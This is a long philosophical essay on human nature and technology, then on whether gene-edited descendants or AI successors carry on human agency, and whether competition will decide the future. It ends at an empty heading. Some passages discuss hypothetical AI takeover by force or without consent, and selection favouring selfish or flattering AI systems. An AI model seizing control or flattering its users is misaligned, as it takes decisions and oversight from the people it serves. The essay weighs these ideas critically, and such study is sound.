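Archaeologists trace early dairying through fat that soaked into cooking pots. They compare the carbon isotopes in the two main fatty acids, and a difference of −3.1 parts per thousand or lower indicates milk from animals such as cows, sheep and goats. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) compiles 6,899 animal-fat residues from 554 sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500. The residues show that people used milk across most of Europe from the arrival of farming. Greece is an exception, but people there may have kept milk in other containers.

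The study also uses DNA from 1,786 prehistoric people in Europe and Asia. The earliest known carrier of the European variant lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant did not become reasonably common until about 2000 BC. *From bowls to pots* examines the pots of farmers in north-west Turkey who were dairying before 6000 BC. So people used milk for at least 4,000 years before many of them could fully digest it as adults.

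The spread of the variant fits an advantage of 1.1 to 1.7% per generation. In the simplest model, each generation multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by 1 + s, where p is the variant's share of all copies of the gene and s is the advantage. If s is 1.5% and a generation lasts 28 years, p takes about 310 generations, or 8,600 years, to rise from 1% to 50%. About three quarters of people would then have at least one copy. An advantage too small for anyone to notice could therefore spread a rare variant to most of a population in roughly the time since farming reached Europe. Today p is about 75% in the British Isles and 5% in south-west Asia.

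It is much less clear why the variant helped. If the benefit came simply from drinking milk, the variant should have spread fastest where people used the most milk. But the amount of milk fat found in pots predicts its spread no better than assuming the variant gave the same advantage everywhere. The trait also does little for people now. In a sample of about 337,000 British adults, 92% of those without it still mainly used fresh cow's milk, and the variant made no meaningful difference to bone density, lifespan or number of children.

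The 2022 study proposes that lacking the trait was harmful mainly during famine or disease. Diarrhoea is a nuisance to a healthy person but can kill someone who is starving or already ill. To test this, the researchers used swings in population size as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for disease. The genetic data were 689 times more probable if selection followed the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density. These ratios compare only the models that the researchers tried. A model based on sunlight, which affects vitamin D, also fitted the data better than one based on milk use.

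*Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection* (Curtis, 2023) suggests a simpler benefit, that people with the trait get more energy from the same milk. A litre of cow's milk contains nearly 50 grams of lactose, which gives someone who can digest it perhaps 100 to 200 kilocalories. That would hardly matter to a well-fed adult in modern Britain, so the British data are only weak evidence against this idea.

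Studies also disagree about when the lactase variant began to spread. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* dates the start of its spread to about 6,000 years ago, before herders from the Eurasian steppe expanded into Europe. *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* concludes that the variant was absent from Europe until those herders arrived, and detects selection for it only in the historical period. Many neighbouring variants began to spread earlier than the lactase variant, so something other than milk may have driven part of the change in that stretch of DNA.

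In South Asia, the world's largest producer of milk, selection seems to have played little part in whether most people can digest milk as adults. In the preprint *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025) analysed about 8,000 genomes and found that the frequency of the variant behind this trait closely follows how much steppe ancestry people have. The exceptions are the Toda and the Gujjar, the only two herding groups in the data. About 90% of people in these groups have the trait, compared with under 7% across South India. Each group contributed only about 20 people, but steppe ancestry is unusually common around the lactase gene in both, which points to strong selection. A population can therefore consume a great deal of milk without evolving to digest it, perhaps because much of it is eaten as yogurt or cheese.

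Even so, adults could not benefit from digesting animal milk until some people kept animals and milked them. Lactase persistence in any one person arises from genes, but we can't explain why those genes are common in the British Isles without mentioning livestock. Showing that a trait is genetic therefore does not show that it is independent of technology.

Fukuyama could accept all this and keep his definition. Most adults lack lactase persistence, so it is not typical of the species and falls outside human nature as he defines it. Small teeth and dexterous hands would be harder to reconcile with his view because nearly everyone has them, but the evidence that technology caused these traits is much weaker.

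### What learning to read does to the brain

Technology can also change people without changing their genes. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so evolution cannot have produced a brain region specifically for reading. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. A patch on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responded much more strongly to writing in good readers than in people who could not read. Most of the changes appeared even in those who had learned as adults.

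Dehaene and colleagues expected reading to take over brain tissue that had other uses, and they found a small effect of this kind. In the patch used for reading, faces produced a weaker response in readers than in illiterate people of similar social background, but the strongest responses to faces, which occurred in nearby tissue, were no weaker in readers. Some other differences between the groups were associated with living in a town or in the countryside, so it is hard to isolate the effect of literacy by comparing adults with such different lives.

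Experiments avoid part of this problem. In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned five-year-olds to 30 hours of teaching in either letters or spoken language over two weeks. Activity in the visual cortex changed differently in the two groups. But two weeks was too short to produce a region that favoured words, and much of the difference came from a weaker response to words in the spoken-language group. In the letters group, responses to words and faces tended to rise together, which is the opposite of what competition between them predicts.

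In *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates* (2017), Skeide, Kumar and colleagues spent six months teaching 21 illiterate adults in northern India to read and compared them with nine who had no lessons. In the learners, activity in the visual cortex became more closely coordinated with activity in deeper parts of the brain that help direct the eyes and attention. The sample was small, and the other nine did nothing comparable, so the study can't rule out that practice with any complicated symbols would have had the same effect.

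These results fit Clark's view, since a recent invention reorganizes the brains of those who learn to use it. They give less support to the claim that reading is part of human nature, because the children of readers have to learn from scratch and someone who never learns is no less human. Fukuyama would say that reading comes from the environment, while the brain's ability to adapt to it comes from genes. The region that responds to writing is in the same place in readers from every culture studied, which suggests that the brain's existing organization limits how a new technology can change it.

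### From cause to definition

Suppose that the disputed cases all turned out in technology's favour, and that tools and cooking really did give humans their hands, teeth and brains. Someone might then argue as follows:

1. Technology helped to cause traits that are typical of humans.
2. Those traits are part of human nature.
3. So technology is part of human nature.

The conclusion follows only if whatever causes a part of human nature is itself part of human nature. That premise would count far too many things as human nature. Key mentions the sickle-cell variant, which protects against malaria and spread among West African farmers because clearing forest for crops increased the number of mosquitoes. Farming helped make the variant common, but a biologist can define it completely by its DNA and its effect on blood, without mentioning farming.

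Gehlen could reply that humans still depend on technology, because people with small teeth and short guts need someone to prepare their food. This is a better argument, and it shows that no accurate description of how humans live could leave technology out. But humans also depend on oxygen, which nobody includes in the definition of a human being, so needing technology doesn't make it part of what humans are.

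Whether technology belongs in the definition depends on the account of human nature. If descent makes us human, technology has no place in the definition, however much it shaped our ancestors. If human nature is a list of typical traits, using technology is on the list, along with walking upright. Stotz and Griffiths count the environments that people make for their children as part of human nature, so for them technology is part of it too.

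It is hard to define humans as the animals that use technology, because other animals use tools too. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, and *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees* compares their stones with ones from Olduvai Gorge, an early human site in Tanzania. A stricter test would be cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it inherits. Key cites evidence that human ancestors depended on it by about 600,000 years ago, long before *Homo sapiens*, so extinct species would probably meet this test too. This overlap with other species would not matter on Machery's account, in which a trait can belong to human nature without being unique to humans.

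Fukuyama's best reply is that human nature includes a capacity for technology, which we can define without naming any particular technology, just as we can define a capacity for language without mentioning English. It might be the ability to make things that extend what the body can do, to learn from others how to make them, and to pass on improvements. This capacity could be typical of the species and depend on genes, while stone flakes, ploughs and computers remain outside human nature. The reply would also make the objection he raises against himself part of his answer, because an ability to modify ourselves can be one of the things humans have in common.

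Stiegler and Clark would answer that people acquire the capacity by using tools and do not have it beforehand. The Indian villagers are some evidence against this, at least for reading. They had lived without reading for about 30 years and still made progress within six months, so their ability to learn it had survived without use. But they had grown up with many other tools. Testing the claim for technology in general would require raising children without any made things, which would be unethical.

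I think the reply succeeds against anyone who says that a definition of human nature has to mention some actual technology. But the phrase "make things" still contains the idea of technology. A biologist could perhaps replace that phrase with more basic abilities such as gripping, planning, imitating and teaching. The definition would then not refer to technology, but readers might not realize that it described a toolmaker.

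More excavation is unlikely to settle whether human nature can be separated from technology. Tools made of wood and plant fibre rot, so archaeologists may never know whether the earliest human ancestors used tools. They know of no human population that lived without them. Even if humans have always had technology, it would not follow that technology is part of the definition of a human. In a standard example from philosophy, every animal with a heart also has kidneys, but having a heart and having kidneys are different properties.

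## Whether altered humans or AI successors would carry on human agency

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of human nature, they could still disagree about whether some choice thousands of years from now was a human choice. The chooser might be a distant descendant with edited genes, or a machine. People who argue about this usually rely on one of four tests, often without saying which:

- Species: the being belongs to *Homo sapiens*.
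- Descent: the being comes from humans, by birth or in some other way.
- Values: the being cares about roughly what humans care about now.
- Authorization: living humans knowingly gave the being its power to decide, and could take it back.

Belonging to the human species and descending from humans are different tests, because lineages split. Just as humans descend from apes that were not human, something could descend from humans without being human.

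### Four tests and four cases

Two of the four beings in the table are AI systems. One learned from human books, films and conversations but pursues its own goals, while the other follows human instructions.

| Later being | Species | Descent | Values | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically altered descendant | Yes, unless the lineage has split | Yes | Probably, unless the changes affect motives | Not usually, but nor do ordinary children have it |
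| Brain emulation | No | Yes, if copying counts | Yes at first, less certain later | Only if people gave it power |
| AI trained on human culture with its own goals | No | Only if learning from humans counts | Some overlap, no guarantee | Only if people gave it power and can withdraw it |
| AI that carries out human instructions | No | Only if learning from humans counts | It serves the values of whoever instructs it | Yes, as far as the instructions go |

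The altered descendant and the obedient AI get nearly opposite results on the tests of species and authorization. Nobody authorizes the descendant, but nobody thinks ordinary children need their dead grandparents' permission to run the world. The AI fails the species test, but it may carry out human choices more faithfully than any child would, much as an executor distributes a dead woman's money to the people she chose.

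The more the instructions specify, the more the AI resembles an executor. If people tell it to build a dam at a certain bend in a river, they have chosen the dam themselves. Telling it to do whatever is best for the next million years means choosing to let the AI make nearly all the decisions.

An AI successor could share human values without carrying on human agency. If an AI took over by force and then did exactly what humanity would have wanted, people might be delighted with the result, but they would have had no part in it. Human agency can also continue without shared values. People in 1700 would have hated many of the things their descendants chose, but those were still human choices.

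Emulations are the hardest case for a criterion based on descent. An emulation remembers being a particular person and starts out with her values, so in some ways it is closer to her than her children, who get half her genes and none of her memories. But if copying counts as descent, it is not obvious why learning from human writing shouldn't count too, which would make any chatbot a descendant of humans. Anyone who relies on descent therefore has to explain which kinds count and why.

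*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom 2005) argues that a being's dignity depends on what it is and what it could become, not on its pedigree. That may well be right, but it concerns how to treat a being, and an emulation could have every right that a human has without its decisions being ours.

While humans are alive to give or withdraw authorization, that test mostly determines whether machines carry on human agency. Once humans are gone, only the other three tests apply, and they give conflicting results for emulations.

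None of the tests depends on where a being got its aims. If parents edited a daughter's genes so that she wanted what they wanted, she would pass the tests of species, descent and values, but it would still be odd to say that she was simply making her own choices.

### Habermas on designed people

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, built an argument against genetic enhancement around such cases. It goes roughly like this:

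1. To be free, people have to see themselves as the authors of their own lives, with aims that are their own.
2. For that, they need to distinguish what they are from what other people have made of them.
3. They can do so because each of them started from a body that no other person designed.
4. Parents who enhance a child's genes put their own intentions into that starting point.
5. A child can argue with her upbringing, since parents raise her through words and reasons that she may later reject. She cannot argue with her genome.
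6. So if she rejects what her parents intended, she cannot be the undivided author of her life.

Habermas also argues that designing people threatens the assumption that people meet as equals. Children grow up and stop depending on their parents, but a designed person can never trade places with her designer. Habermas makes an exception for preventing extreme evils, such as a terrible disease, because we can assume that the child would have consented.

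He argues that a designed child might suffer, not that every one would. If parents give a girl a talent for music, she may love music, make their aim her own and lose nothing, but nobody can rule out that she will hate it.

The usual objection is that upbringing also shapes people without their consent. A child picks up a first language and an accent before anyone can give her reasons for them. As an adult she can leave her parents' church, but she cannot change which language she grew up speaking. She can also refuse to play the violin, whatever her genes are. The difference between an upbringing she can contest and genes she cannot therefore looks like a matter of degree.

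Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, answers that this does not change Habermas's verdict on genetic enhancement, because possible conflict between parents and children is a problem in both cases. That is true, but if the difference is one of degree, Habermas has given a reason to worry about controlling parents in general, and not much reason to put a special limit on altering the genome.

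Other critics accuse Habermas of genetic determinism, the belief that genes determine what a person will be like. Wienmeister defends him by reading the argument as one about how people understand themselves, whatever the exact influence of their genes. This reading makes the argument compatible with biology, but dependent on what designed people would think of their own lives. There is hardly any evidence about that, because the first gene-edited children, twin girls whose birth the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018, are still too young to provide much.

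Bostrom replies that someone whose parents selected her genes has as much choice as someone whose genes came from chance, and perhaps more, since health and intelligence on balance give her more options in life. He points out that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived through in vitro fertilization. This precedent is weaker than he suggests, because in vitro fertilization changes where conception happens, while Habermas objects to parents deciding what the child will be like.

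Bostrom's other example against Habermas is better. Suppose that playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical. Nobody would ban it just because a child might later feel programmed by her parents. Yet the parents would have influenced a particular trait before she was born, when she could not respond. Habermas would have to object to playing Mozart too, or explain why changing genes is different.

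Bostrom also doubts that genetic design is irreversible. The philosopher Hans Jonas feared that the dead would hold the living in bondage. Bostrom replies that later generations will probably have better technology and could undo what they disliked. They could perhaps undo it for their own children, but an adult would find it much harder to undo the effects of genes that had already helped to build her brain.

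If Habermas is right, a generation that designs its heirs extends its own agency by reducing theirs. An AI whose makers chose its goals would be the extreme case, because it would have no beginning that others did not design. People disagree about whether such an AI could still be free, but its makers could hardly claim to have left the future open.

### Dignity and giftedness

In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama's case against altering human nature also concerns equality, but he argues from dignity. He holds that some essential human quality, which he calls Factor X, gives every human a higher moral status than the rest of the natural world. He thinks equal rights depend on everyone having this quality, however much people differ in talent or strength, and he warns that giving up this idea would be dangerous. Bostrom takes the worry to be that infants, disabled people or everyone without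 enhancements might lose some of their current status if there were new kinds of enhanced people.

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of dignity: moral status, which is a right to a basic level of respect, and excellence or worthiness, which people have to very different degrees. He sees no reason why enhanced beings could not have both. He also rejects the idea that the total amount of moral status is fixed. Western societies extended full status to men without property, to women and to people who were not white, and nobody else had to lose theirs.

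This history is only limited evidence against Fukuyama, because the people whom these societies came to recognize were about as capable as those who recognized them. It is less clear what would happen between ordinary humans and beings who could outthink them at everything. Bostrom answers that peaceful societies already protect people of very unequal abilities, and that enhanced people would probably form a continuum with everyone else rather than a separate group. Both points depend on enhancement being gradual. He separately discusses a being powerful enough to take over the planet, and says that its creator would have to make sure it had humane inclinations.

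In *The Case Against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to what he calls hyperagency, the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. He thinks it destroys our appreciation of talents and children as gifts. Because parents do not choose what their children will be like, they learn what the theologian William F. May calls an "openness to the unbidden". Sandel thinks that autonomy is the wrong thing to worry about. No child chooses her genes, so a child whose genes were designed is no less free than any other, and concern for children's autonomy cannot explain why people feel uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.

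In his 2004 Atlantic essay, Sandel grants that designing a child is similar in spirit to high-pressure parenting, and concludes that there is something wrong with high-pressure parenting. This position is more consistent than objecting only to genetic changes. He also suggests that a coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Successful people who no longer thought of their talents as luck might feel that they owed nothing to anyone else.

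The last prediction is doubtful. A girl whose parents bought her talents did no more to earn them than someone who got them by chance, so she has as much reason to share her good fortune, though she may not realize it.

Sandel allows medicine, which he regards as honouring nature rather than mastering it. His example of growth hormone shows how hard it is to separate the two. Doctors prescribe it for children whose bodies make too little, but it also makes healthy children taller, and by 1996 children with no medical problem received 40% of prescriptions. A short boy can be teased for his height whether the cause is a hormone deficiency or having short parents.

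The bioethicist Leon Kass makes a similar appeal to nature's gifts, and Bostrom replies that these gifts include cancer, dementia and a susceptibility to commit murder. Buchanan (2008), in *Human nature and enhancement*, generalizes this kind of reply in two claims. The first is that altering or even destroying human nature is not wrong in itself, because human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones, and there is no reason to think that removing some of the bad would endanger the good so much that it would be impermissible. The second is that we could still tell good from bad afterwards, because we already judge human nature by standards of our own.

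The second claim is hard to deny. Anyone who regrets that humans are prone to cruelty is already judging human nature by a standard that cannot come simply from what humans are like. The first depends on whether the bad traits can be separated from the good ones. The partiality that makes people devoted to their own children also leads them to favor relatives for jobs, and it is not obvious that anyone could remove the nepotism and keep the devotion. Buchanan's claim leaves room for caution in such cases, because it rules out only the view that changing human nature is wrong whatever the result.

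A more modest defence of human nature is that it is ours. People may love their home town without thinking it the best in the world, and they may be attached to human nature in the same way. That attachment gives them a reason to keep something of what they are, but not to stop others from changing.

### Accepting AI heirs

Some people would be content for AI to replace humans altogether. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass people and eventually become independent, while biological humans faded out. He described the machines as humanity's offspring and saw this outcome more as successful parenthood than as defeat.

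The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI risk of treating AIs as alien and of seeking too much control over the values that will steer the future. He compares AIs with ordinary human descendants, whose values would also drift far from ours if nobody built AI.

*AI must serve human flourishing*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, claims that Google's co-founder Larry Page is content for AI to replace humanity and calls people who object "speciesists". The piece is a hostile, second-hand account, so it is weak evidence of what Page thinks. The charge of speciesism is fairly easy to answer, because people can object to being replaced without thinking that humans are superior, just as a tenant can object to eviction even if the next tenant would take better care of the flat.

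The parenthood comparison supports part of Moravec's position, because good parents let their children form their own values. But parents normally expect to survive their children's coming of age, and children inherit most of their emotional makeup from their parents, which an AI need not do. The machines might also have no experiences, in which case it is doubtful that anyone would inherit the world.

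Even a splendid AI civilization would be an exercise of human agency only in a limited sense. If people freely handed over the future, that decision would be theirs, but what the AIs did afterward would not be, just as someone who gives away a fortune doesn't choose how the recipient spends it. If the AIs took over without human consent, humans would not have made even the decision to hand over the future.

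In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort about the wish to control future values. In a 2024 lecture on the essays, he traces this wish to the ideas that nature is indifferent to what is good and that intelligent beings do not come to share values as they get smarter. An AI that cared only about paperclips could reflect for a million years and merely get a better theory of paperclips. On this view, neither nature nor intelligence will reliably produce a good future, so somebody with the right values has to steer.

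But the same reasoning applies to other humans. Libertarians and utilitarians can agree on many policies today, but they might disagree completely about how to arrange every atom in the universe. If small differences in values grow this way whenever someone has enough power, you could not trust even a superintelligent version of your own mother. Carlsmith admits that he has no tight argument that differences do grow this way, and he does not endorse the conclusion. If it were right, a strict test of continuity in values would exclude nearly everyone except the person applying it, so it would be useless for judging whether humans still choose.

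Carlsmith prefers to start from the ways people with different values already live together, such as tolerance, respect for boundaries and a balance of power. He thinks these practices offer guidance about AI, though he doubts they are enough to secure a good future. He also insists that opposing the death of every human requires no special philosophy.

Carlsmith also considers C. S. Lewis's argument in *The Abolition of Man* that people who believe in no objective morality must be acting as tyrants when they try to shape the values of later generations. He mostly disagrees. He argues that creating Bob instead of Alice overrides nobody's will, whereas brainwashing Alice until she resembles Bob overrides hers. This distinction is a better reply to Lewis than to Habermas, whose objection is one Bob himself could raise once he exists and has opinions. It also makes retraining an AI that already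 has goals look more troubling than building a new one, at least if the AI can be wronged.

### Religious and humanist statements

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, begins from the Christian teaching that intelligence is an essential part of how God created humans in his image. It connects this gift with the biblical call to "till" and "keep" the earth. The note describes AI as "an extension of human power", according to *Morality of AI depends on human choices*, from the US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB). It also warns against "creating a substitute for God", as the Jesuit magazine *America* reports. Tornielli's *AI* (2025), published in the Vatican's newspaper, concludes that AI is a tool that performs tasks and does not think.

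On this view, there can be no AI heir, and some human is responsible for whatever an AI does. That fits an AI that carries out instructions, but it fits poorly with one that pursues goals nobody gave it. Such a system could take decisions away from humans without thinking in Tornielli's sense. Those who accept the claim about God's image can conclude that a machine is no substitute for a person, but not that people will stay in charge of machines.

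The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, launched a Council on AI Ethics in 2026. *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, an essay from The Hastings Center, says the council was modeled on the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired from 2001 to 2005, and that the new council's first publication reflects his interest in what it means to stay human. That publication, *Offloading Ourselves* in The New Atlantis, starts from the "jarring experience" of meeting a technology that imitates people and in some ways surpasses them. The council considers job loss, bias and the trade-off between speed and safety vital concerns, but thinks they leave out the deepest questions, about human meaning and purpose.

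These questions only partly overlap with the question of long-run agency. The people in Bales's example, who live well on Earth in a galaxy run by AI, could have a rich sense of purpose, while another community could have great power over the future without knowing what to do with it.

A much broader coalition issued a declaration of "pro-human" principles in March 2026. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced it for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and listed faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and progressive organizations among its backers. *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, a report in Dawn, names the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative media figure Steve Bannon among the signatories. The declaration bears on whether living humans have authorized AI heirs, since its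 signatories in effect refused to hand over the future, though their signatures don't show that such heirs would be bad.

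## The argument that competition will decide the future

People who refuse to hand over the future to AI can still lose it if their competitors don't refuse. If one country bans AI successors while its rivals grow richer and stronger by building them, the ban may only make that country fall behind. Assadi argues that this kind of competition could lead, without anyone taking control, to an evolutionary future that almost no one would have chosen.

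### What makes a future evolutionary

An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad, and a future can include competition without being evolutionary. If a parliament lets firms compete because it wants lower prices, it has chosen competition for a purpose. A compromise that fully satisfies no one also counts as chosen, as long as the dominant actors could have agreed to it beforehand.

In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi adds that what matters is what people would have chosen in advance. Those who live in the resulting world will probably approve of it, because many arrangements work better when their participants like them.

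Competition could eventually settle into a stable outcome. So far, new technology has kept changing which practices give a society an advantage. Farming societies outcompeted foragers, and industry later transformed farming societies. If invention eventually slows down, the practices that work best at that point could stay dominant indefinitely.

Competition could also change what the actors want. Suppose software minds do most of the work, and firms keep copying the ones that work hardest. After many rounds of copying, most minds might love their jobs and have no interest in music. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might lose consciousness because it didn't help them work. Even if somebody then ended the competition, it would already have shaped the preferences of those deciding what to do next.

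*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that the resulting AIs will probably be selfish, but Lewontin's conditions don't establish that. Dogs meet them too, and people have bred most dogs to be friendly. As long as customers decide which AI systems get copied, selection favours whatever customers respond to, which might be flattery. The case for selfishness is stronger if AIs control their own copying, or if fierce competition leaves their owners little choice about which ones to use.

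Competition does not seem this powerful today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hurt their economies. Assadi replies that people can make such choices today because output is growing faster than population, and that technology changes too quickly for selection to eliminate bad practices. Output may not keep outpacing population, since growth will presumably reach physical limits one day and digital minds could multiply very fast. He admits it is debatable whether population growth would return people to subsistence.

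### How farming spread

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than foragers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over land. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. A band that took up farming to compete with its neighbours was not choosing a world of farmers, and nobody in the Stone Age could have organized a global decision about whether to farm.

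Most people would probably not have chosen farming, because early farmers seem to have been less healthy than foragers. Assadi cites reviews by the anthropologists Clark Spencer Larsen and Patricia Lambert showing that farmers' skeletons often have more tooth decay, signs of infection and defects that form in a child's enamel when illness or hunger interrupts its growth. In some regions farmers were also shorter. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it.

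Skeletons can be misleading evidence of health, because disease takes time to mark bone. Someone with damaged bones may have survived an illness that killed a weaker person before it could mark their bones. The evidence also varies by region. But poor health would not have stopped farmers from spreading, since a population grows if enough of its children survive, even if they are short or sickly.

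Other accounts give choice a larger role. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow argue that people in the Middle East cultivated cereals for about three thousand years before fully domesticating them, which suggests that they were in no hurry to become farmers. Graeber and Wengrow also argue that foragers in California knew about farming and rejected it.

These cases show that communities could make choices about farming and sometimes keep to them for a very long time, but they don't show that anyone chose the eventual result. California's foragers kept their way of life until people from farming societies arrived and took their land, as Assadi's account would predict.

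Assadi is modest about the farming example. Early farmers left no written accounts, and he allows that farming may even have been better than foraging, in which case the outcome was good but still unchosen. One plausible example shows that competition can settle something this important, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

### World government

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack.

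A world government would have a monopoly on legitimate force over all of humanity, so it could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but lead to a future nobody wants. Countries might form one voluntarily. Political units have grown from bands to empires and superpowers, and the trend may continue, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. International bodies today mostly lack the power to compel countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear energy from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it cannot send an army.

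The alternative is conquest, which AGI could make easier by speeding up one country's growth. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. This looks too high, because Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's rose by a factor of about 17, and the same factor would take a country from 15% to about 76%. That might still be enough to win a conventional war, but nuclear weapons let much poorer countries resist. If several countries got AGI at about the same time, the balance of power might hardly change.

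The government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable. AGI could help with this if it can run institutions without ageing or changing its goals.

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson also points out that if a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who are good at gaining influence over it. The government would therefore have to control the competition for its favour, which no government has ever fully managed.

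### Coordination between powers

Separate powers could instead agree to hold back. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at each. They policed the system themselves. Countries have also agreed to limit their use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Rivals often fail to agree because each has information that it cannot safely share. A country may be unable to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing how to prevent the retaliation. Promises are also hard to enforce. Two countries might agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and so give it 60% of the disputed resources. That country could then use those resources to demand more, so the other might prefer to fight while it still can.

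AGI could ease both problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI delegates could negotiate and then forget everything except the deal, which would let them discuss secrets that human diplomats could not reveal. Rivals might also jointly build machines to enforce their treaties.

But each side would have to trust the machines, and a 2015 programming contest shows why that is difficult. Contestants wrote software for inspecting nuclear weapons that appeared to work properly but was secretly designed to give false results. The winning program could identify an object containing very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. AGI systems may be even harder to check than ordinary code if they resemble today's neural networks.

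Assadi considers whether better evidence or moral reflection will bring people's values closer together, which would leave powers with less to negotiate about. He also considers whether growing wealth will make conflict less attractive, because rich people get less out of each extra dollar. But that diminishing benefit is a fact about present human psychology, and digital minds might never feel that they had enough.

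### An advantage for defence

If defence were much easier than attack, a group could live as it liked without anyone else's agreement. Assadi suggests that the Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, could once do this because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Space might offer similar protection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the distances between settlements would make attacks require more resources and give groups less reason to attack. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely.

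In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith questions people's confidence that defence will beat attack in space. AGI would design weapons as well as defences, and nobody knows which it would improve more. Even perfect defences would not stop competition within a colony, where rival factions might remake it in ways none of them wanted.

### How likely an evolutionary future is

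Assadi puts the argument in the form of a lower bound. If W is a world government, C is strong coordination and D is a strong defensive advantage, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no W) × P(no C, given no W) × P(no D, given no W and no C)

He does not give numbers, but if the three probabilities were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, their product would be 0.21. This assumes that humanity does not go extinct or lose control to AI first. A 10% chance that one of these happens would lower the figure to 0.21 × 0.9, or about 0.19.

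The product is a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three safeguards are missing. If the chance in that case were 80%, worlds without the safeguards would contribute only about 0.17, before any adjustment for extinction. Other worlds could add to the total, since a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The product is therefore best treated as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

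Assadi concludes that anyone who dismisses the possibility must hold some very confident beliefs about the future, but the formula requires a little less confidence than that. Someone who gives each safeguard a 78% chance of working, even if the earlier ones have failed, gets a product of only about 0.01, and none of those beliefs is extreme. The weak point is the assumption that later safeguards would still have a 78% chance after earlier ones failed, because the hostility that prevented a world government would probably make treaties harder too.

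### Competing now and choosing later

Competition might not change people's values even without these safeguards. Paul Christiano argues in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that anyone who cares about the far future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they want the resources for. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people can expand as aggressively as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself, and create the happy people later. Selection would then favour patience rather than selfishness, much as patient investors end up with most of the money.

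Christiano gives two reasons why competition shaped values in the past. Animals do not plan far ahead, so evolution had to give them a direct desire for food and offspring. Human parents also cannot copy their values into their children. Machines might be able to plan far ahead and copy their values exactly. A commenter on his essay doubts that machines with such stable values would be efficient enough to survive competition with other designs. Nobody has built such a machine to test this.

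Patience does not guarantee good values, however. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models the spread of values with a standard equation from evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate. In one example, people who share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. A group of fanatics, who care just as much about the future, starts at 0.2% and spreads at 1.8, while everyone else spreads at 1. Christiano's group grows to just over 20% and then shrinks as the fanatics take over. Crawford chose these rates as an illustration and thinks it implausible that any group would keep such a lead forever.

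The fanatics in this example get the future they wanted, but it would still be an evolutionary future by Assadi's definition, because almost no one at the start would have chosen it. The winners could thus keep their agency by being patient, while everyone else lost theirs.

Carlsmith objects that waiting may be a competitive disadvantage. He imagines "locusts", beings that value only growth and would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. Anyone who wanted to use that galaxy for something else would fall behind. Coordination can end a race that all the competitors dislike, but it cannot stop locusts, because they want to keep going. People who refuse to lie, or who have fragile human bodies to protect, could be at a disadvantage for similar reasons. The size of these disadvantages depends partly on the physics of space travel, which Carlsmith does not claim to know.

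### Whether to prevent it

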